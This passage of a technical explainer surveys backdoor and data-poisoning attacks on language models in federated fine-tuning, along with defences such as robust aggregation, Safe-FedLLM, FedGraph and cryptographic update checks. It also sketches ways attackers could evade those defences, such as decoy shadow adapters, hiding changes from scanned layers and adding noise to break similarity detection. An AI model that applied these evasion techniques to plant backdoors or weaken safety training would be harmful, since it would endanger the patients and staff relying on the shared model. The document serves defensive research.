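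The method is weaker when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one text was related to Harry Potter.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched the weights for backdoor triggers without running the model. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It found none of 16 backdoors when the attacker kept them out of the layers the method scans and filled those layers with other changes.

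*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A hospital could reject a model based on a flag alone. But a scan of the foundation model's weights would find nothing if the attacker changed only the system prompt, as in the experiments with GPT-4. The small coding model would contain the backdoor, but a scanner that needs generated text could not examine it because the model outputs only diagnostic codes.

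## Malicious clients that corrupt the shared model

One or more malicious clients can also use the updates they send during training to corrupt the server's model or an adapter that all the clients share. These attackers see the shared model in every round but not the other clients' updates.

Suppose ten hospitals train a LoRA adapter that helps the provider's model answer questions from staff. An intruder controls the training computers at three of them and wants the model to tell anyone who asks how to forge a prescription.

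### Teaching the shared model to answer harmful requests

Ye, Chai and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2025, first posted in June 2024). In federated instruction tuning, clients train a model on pairs of requests and answers. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and each client had 500 pairs. The honest clients used real chatbot conversations from the LMSYS-Chat and WildChat datasets. The malicious clients used harmful requests paired with answers that complied, which came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from another language model (MaliciousGen). The malicious clients otherwise trained exactly as the honest ones did.

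In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients to train a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 7B. The table shows what percentage of responses to harmful requests the MD-Judge classifier rated as safe. The last column gives scores out of 10 for answers to ordinary requests.

| Honest data | Harmful data | Safe, no attack | Safe, attack | Safe, best of six defences | Safe, after repair | Helpfulness: no attack, attack, repair |
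|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 84.2% | 4.19, 4.14, 4.23 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 83.1% | 4.19, 4.19, 4.18 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 82.1% | 4.75, 4.54, 4.33 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 72.5% | 4.75, 4.40, 4.13 |

The attack removed more than half of the safe responses in every setting, while helpfulness fell by 0.35 points at most. It worked about as well with 50 and 100 clients when 30% of them were malicious. However, the experiments started from a pretrained model that had to learn most of its refusals from the honest clients during the same training, so they don't show how quickly the attack would undo the safety training of a finished assistant.

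### Averages that resist outliers

The six defences replace or adjust the ordinary average, an approach called robust aggregation. Suppose five hospitals each send one number. Four are honest and send 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3. The fifth is the attacker and sends 48.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 48) / 5 | 12 |
| Median | Middle value of 1, 2, 3, 6, 48 | 3 |
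| Norm clipping, limit 8 | (1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 8) / 5 | 4 |
| Krum | Value with the nearest neighbours | 2 |

Krum scores each value by adding up its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and keeps the value with the lowest score. With $n$ clients and $f$ expected attackers, it uses $n - f - 2$ neighbours, which is two here. The value 2 scores 1² + 1² = 2, while 48 scores 42² + 45² = 3,789. For real updates, the server takes the median of each entry separately, but clips or compares each update as a whole.

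These rules work because 48 is so far from the other values. If the attacker sends 5 instead, clipping doesn't change it, and the mean rises only to 3.4. Krum gives the attacker's 5 a score of 5, the same as the honest 1 and 3. The honest 6 now looks the most suspicious, with a score of 10, but it might come from a children's hospital whose notes differ from everyone else's.

### Why the defences missed the harmful updates

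In older attacks on classifiers, a malicious client might label cats as dogs. Its update then pulls the model in the opposite direction to the honest clients' updates, which makes it easier to detect. In instruction tuning, an honest client might train the model to answer a question about sandwiches in detail, while a malicious client trains it to do the same for a question about bombs. Both updates make the model more likely to answer directly, so they point in similar directions.

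Malicious clients are hard to detect because honest clients' updates also differ from one another. Ye and colleagues compared the updates of ten clients that used five different datasets, two of which were harmful, and found that the malicious clients did not form a separate group. The Krum defense gave two honest clients a weight of zero. LoRA makes detection harder because it confines every client's changes to a small set of weights, and an attacker doesn't need an unusually large update to do harm.

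The setup also favoured the attacker. With only three clients per round, attackers would have been in the majority in about 18% of rounds, and a median cannot protect against a majority of attackers. With three updates and one expected attacker, Krum's formula leaves no neighbours to compare each update with. Both rules would have a better chance if all ten hospitals took part in every round.

According to the abstract, existing defences improved safety by at most 4%, but the paper's results show a gain of 5.4 percentage points on MD-Judge and up to 15 points on a simpler test that searches for certain phrases. These gains are far too small to restore the model's safety.

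### Repairing the model after training

Ye and colleagues repair the model by having the server fine-tune the finished adapter on 1,000 examples for 500 steps. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers. The server can take them from an existing dataset or have either another language model or the damaged model itself write them. The table shows the results with examples written by another language model, which worked best. The repaired models were safer than models that had not been attacked, though helpfulness fell slightly in the WildChat settings.

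The repair requires the provider running the server to know what kind of damage to look for. The provider can expect attacks on the model's refusals and write suitable examples, but is much less likely to guess that a hospital has taught the model to assign a wrong code after a particular phrase.

### Safe-FedLLM: a classifier for updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, look for malicious clients during training. Their system, posted in January, uses a classifier that they train beforehand on labelled updates from simulated honest and malicious clients. It looks only at the LoRA matrices $B$ in the model's first layer. If $\tilde x$ is the list of changes to these matrices, scaled to a length of 1, the estimated probability that the client is malicious is

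$$s = \sigma(a^{\top}\tilde x + c),$$

where $a$ and $c$ come from the classifier's training and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Ye and colleagues found no visible groups when they compared whole updates, but a classifier with labelled examples can learn which small differences matter.

The server reduces a suspicious client's weight in the average instead of rejecting its update. One version scores the client's final update, and another scores each of its ten local training steps. Both became less accurate as the shared model changed, so the server stops revising the clients' weights after 20 rounds. In a third version, the client also trains a "shadow" adapter that never enters the shared model, and the server scores that adapter. If the classifier flags a fraction $\rho$ of its steps, the client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$. With half of the steps flagged, the weight is 0.008.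 Among three clients with equal amounts of data, the suspect's share of the average would fall from 33% to 0.4%.

The table shows MD-Judge's safety scores with 30% malicious clients and harmful data from BeaverTails.

| Model and honest data | No attack | Attack | Best of seven older defences | Final update scored | Shadow adapter scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LMSYS-Chat | 75.8% | 14.8% | 20.6% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
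| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | 53.9% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LMSYS-Chat | 96.2% | 44.2% | 67.1% | 56.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildChat | 95.0% | 37.7% | 64.6% | 75.8% | 96.0% |

With 30% malicious clients, the shadow version restored safety almost completely, including with MaliciousGen. With half of the clients malicious, it still did so on Llama when the honest data came from LMSYS-Chat, but with WildChat the safety score was 37% to 42%, compared with about 53% without an attack. On Llama, the shadow version caught at least 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged less than 1% of honest ones. It added five minutes to a training run of two hours and 35 minutes, but doubled the graphics memory from 21 to 41 gigabytes.

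These results come from attackers who did not try to evade the defence. The classifier's training examples and the attacks came from different parts of the same datasets. An attacker who knew about the shadow adapter could train it on harmless conversations and the real adapter on harmful ones, because the client runs both and the design doesn't require it to use the same data. To evade the version that scores final updates, an attacker could leave the first layer unchanged and make the harmful changes in later layers. Tao and colleagues tested neither strategy. They acknowledge that all clients must start from the same LoRA values as the classifier's training examples, and that a different foundation model may need a new classifier.

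### FedGraph: looking for clients that agree too closely

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) detect malicious clients without labelled examples. They argue that attackers who plant the same backdoor send unusually similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary with their data. The server measures the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, and links two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest. Finally, the server clusters these descriptions to look for a majority group of similar clients and ignores the clients outside it.

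Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B Chat, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The attackers used five kinds of trigger, including the word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". The table shows the share of triggered requests that produced the attacker's chosen behaviour, as a range across the models and triggers.

| Attacker's goal | Ordinary averaging | FedGraph |
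|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 28–57% | 0–21% |
| Insult the user | 7–92% | 0–4% |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 21–91% | 0–18% |
| Misjudge film reviews | 51–76% | 29–50% |

According to the abstract, FedGraph consistently brings attack success below 10%, but several results are higher. The figures for film reviews overstate the trigger's effect, because models trained with FedGraph misclassified 30% to 50% of the reviews even without it. In the tests on harmful requests, the models trained with ordinary averaging also complied about as often without the trigger as with it. The attack had weakened their refusals in general, much as Ye and colleagues' attack did.

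When attackers tried to make LLaMA-2 insult the user, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and excluded 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME, an older defence, excluded about half of the honest updates. In a test with 50 clients, FedGraph made each round about 20% longer. Its effect on ordinary performance is unclear. The model trained with FedGraph had a perplexity of 353, which is very poor for a model of this size, compared with over 255,000 for the one trained with ordinary averaging.

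Chen and colleagues discuss attackers who know the defence, but only those who use fewer clients or less poisoned data. A lone attacker escaped detection in 60% to 70% of cases, though its backdoor seldom worked even without a defence. With three attackers and the "Current year: 2024" trigger, FedGraph detected only 17% of malicious updates. The attack succeeded 34% of the time under FedGraph and 31% under ordinary averaging.

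Attackers could also make their updates less alike. If four attackers start with identical updates and each adds its own random noise, 0.6 times as long as the update, their similarity falls from 1 to about 0.74. This is below the threshold, so the links between them disappear. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the honest clients had no links either, so the attackers would look just like them. Much of the noise would cancel in the average, but the backdoor would remain. The defense could also mistake honest clients for attackers, such as three heart clinics with similar patients.

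### The conflict with secure aggregation

Both systems need access to each client's update, but secure aggregation hides the updates because the server could use them to reconstruct the hospitals' notes. In the earlier example, three hospitals sent 5, 7 and 9, and the server obtained only the total, 21. The same total could come from 1, 1 and 19, so the server cannot check whether one of the values is an outlier.

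Some proposals overlook the conflict between hiding client updates from the server and having the server inspect them for attacks. *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) encrypts the updates so that the server can add them up without decrypting any of them. The server then filters out malicious clients by taking the median of the individual updates, but it cannot do this without decrypting every update.

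Ye and colleagues' repair avoids the problem because it needs only the finished model. To stop malicious clients during training, the server needs a way to check updates it cannot read.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) has each client prove that its hidden update is within an agreed limit on either its length or its largest entry. The client first sends commitments, which fix the numbers in its update without revealing them. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server check that the update is within the limit without learning anything else about it. The server can combine the commitments into a commitment to the total, which ties the proof to the values that enter the sum.

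Without a limit on update size, a single client could plant a backdoor in a small image classifier in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A suitable limit stopped this attack. But Lycklama and colleagues also found two ways around the limit. Attackers can use more clients, or they can target inputs that honest clients rarely have. By targeting rare inputs, one malicious client that took part in every round reached 50% success after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 rounds on photographs. Adding an artificial trigger to common inputs made them behave like rare ones.

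Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistence unlikely when a server picks phones at random from a very large pool. Their reasoning does not apply to ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

Later systems made such proofs more practical. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports under 80 seconds of computation per client for an update with 250,000 entries. The LoRA adapters in the Safe-FedLLM and FedGraph experiments had 3.4 million and 16.8 million entries. If the time grows in proportion, each hospital would need about 18 minutes per round for the smaller adapter and 90 minutes for the larger.

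*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with ACORN, RoFL and EIFFeL. EIFFeL is an earlier system that can check client updates against any agreed rule.

| System | What it can check | Rounds of messages per aggregation | Finishes if a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any agreed rule | 4 | Yes |
| RoFL | Length or largest entry | 6 | No |
| ACORN, detection only | Length or largest entry | 7 | No |
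| ACORN, robust version | Length or largest entry | 9–13 with 1,000 clients | Yes |
| Armadillo | Length or largest entry | 3 | Yes |

With the schemes marked "no" in the last column, a single malicious hospital can stop a round. In EIFFeL, each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, which matters less for ten hospitals than for thousands of phones. Armadillo needs about 1.6 times as much computation per client as ACORN's robust version. Armadillo's privacy proof assumes a semi-honest server, and the tested settings assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious, a limit that one malicious hospital in ten would exceed.

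None of these systems runs Safe-FedLLM's classifier or FedGraph's comparisons on hidden updates. Harmful updates in instruction tuning can be as small as those from honest clients, so a size limit would let them through.

### Why clipping and noise cannot stop a group

Differential privacy has the same weakness when a federation uses it against malicious clients. If the server clips every update to length $C$ and averages $n$ of them, one client can move the average by at most $C/n$, but $k$ clients working together can move it by $kC/n$. In Gboard's training, one phone could change an entry by at most one-seventh of the noise's standard deviation. An attacker who controlled 650 of the 6,500 phones could change it by more than 90 standard deviations.

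The formal guarantee also weakens when several hospitals act together, as it does for a patient with many notes. With $\epsilon = 1$ for one hospital and $\delta = 0$, three hospitals together can make a result up to about 20 times as likely as it would otherwise be.

Adding more noise does not solve this, because the model must still be able to learn from the honest hospitals. If it can learn about a rare disease from three honest hospitals despite the noise, it can also learn something harmful from three malicious ones. Chen and colleagues tested noise as a defense with up to four malicious clients out of ten. Noise with an $\epsilon$ of 3 reduced the success rate of all five backdoors to zero, but the model produced gibberish. With FLAME's lighter noise, the backdoors still succeeded 47% to 87% of the time.

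### Checking updates with two servers or trusted hardware

Two servers that don't collude can check more than a size limit. Each client sends each server one share of its update, and the servers test the update using secure multi-party computation. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* described a design of this kind in 2020. In principle, the servers could calculate the distances that Krum needs or the similarities that FedGraph needs, but they must exchange messages every time they multiply hidden numbers.

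ELSA, a later two-server system built for efficiency, checks the length of each update. *Mario*, by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, states that ELSA and similar systems either stop malicious clients only when the servers follow the protocol or don't guarantee a correct result at all.

Lycklama and colleagues agree that two servers make the checks more efficient, but doubt that companies can find a second operator whom everyone trusts. Ma and colleagues add that an outside server brings engineering work and operational risk. Hospitals may be in a better position than phone users, since a hospital association or a regulator could run the second server.

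A trusted execution environment (TEE) could decrypt the hospitals' updates, run any of these filters and release only the filtered average. Attestation would let the hospitals confirm which filter the TEE uses. This would add little computation compared with using cryptographic proofs, but the hospitals' privacy would depend on hardware that physical and software attacks have broken.

If the hospitals upload their training examples instead, as phones do in Google's newer system, the program can check the text. It also computes the updates, so a client cannot enlarge them. A safety classifier can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions paired with a helpful answer far more easily than the resulting change in the weights. A plausible note with the wrong diagnostic code would be harder to catch, because the program would have to know the right code.

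Checking the text also helps when nobody intends an attack. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned examples may be spread across all clients, including honest ones, in which case there is no hostile minority to exclude. *FedDetox* (2026) proposes cleaning the data on each client's own device before training. This protects a hospital that doesn't know its data is harmful, but a malicious hospital can skip the cleaning unless the cleaning runs inside a TEE.
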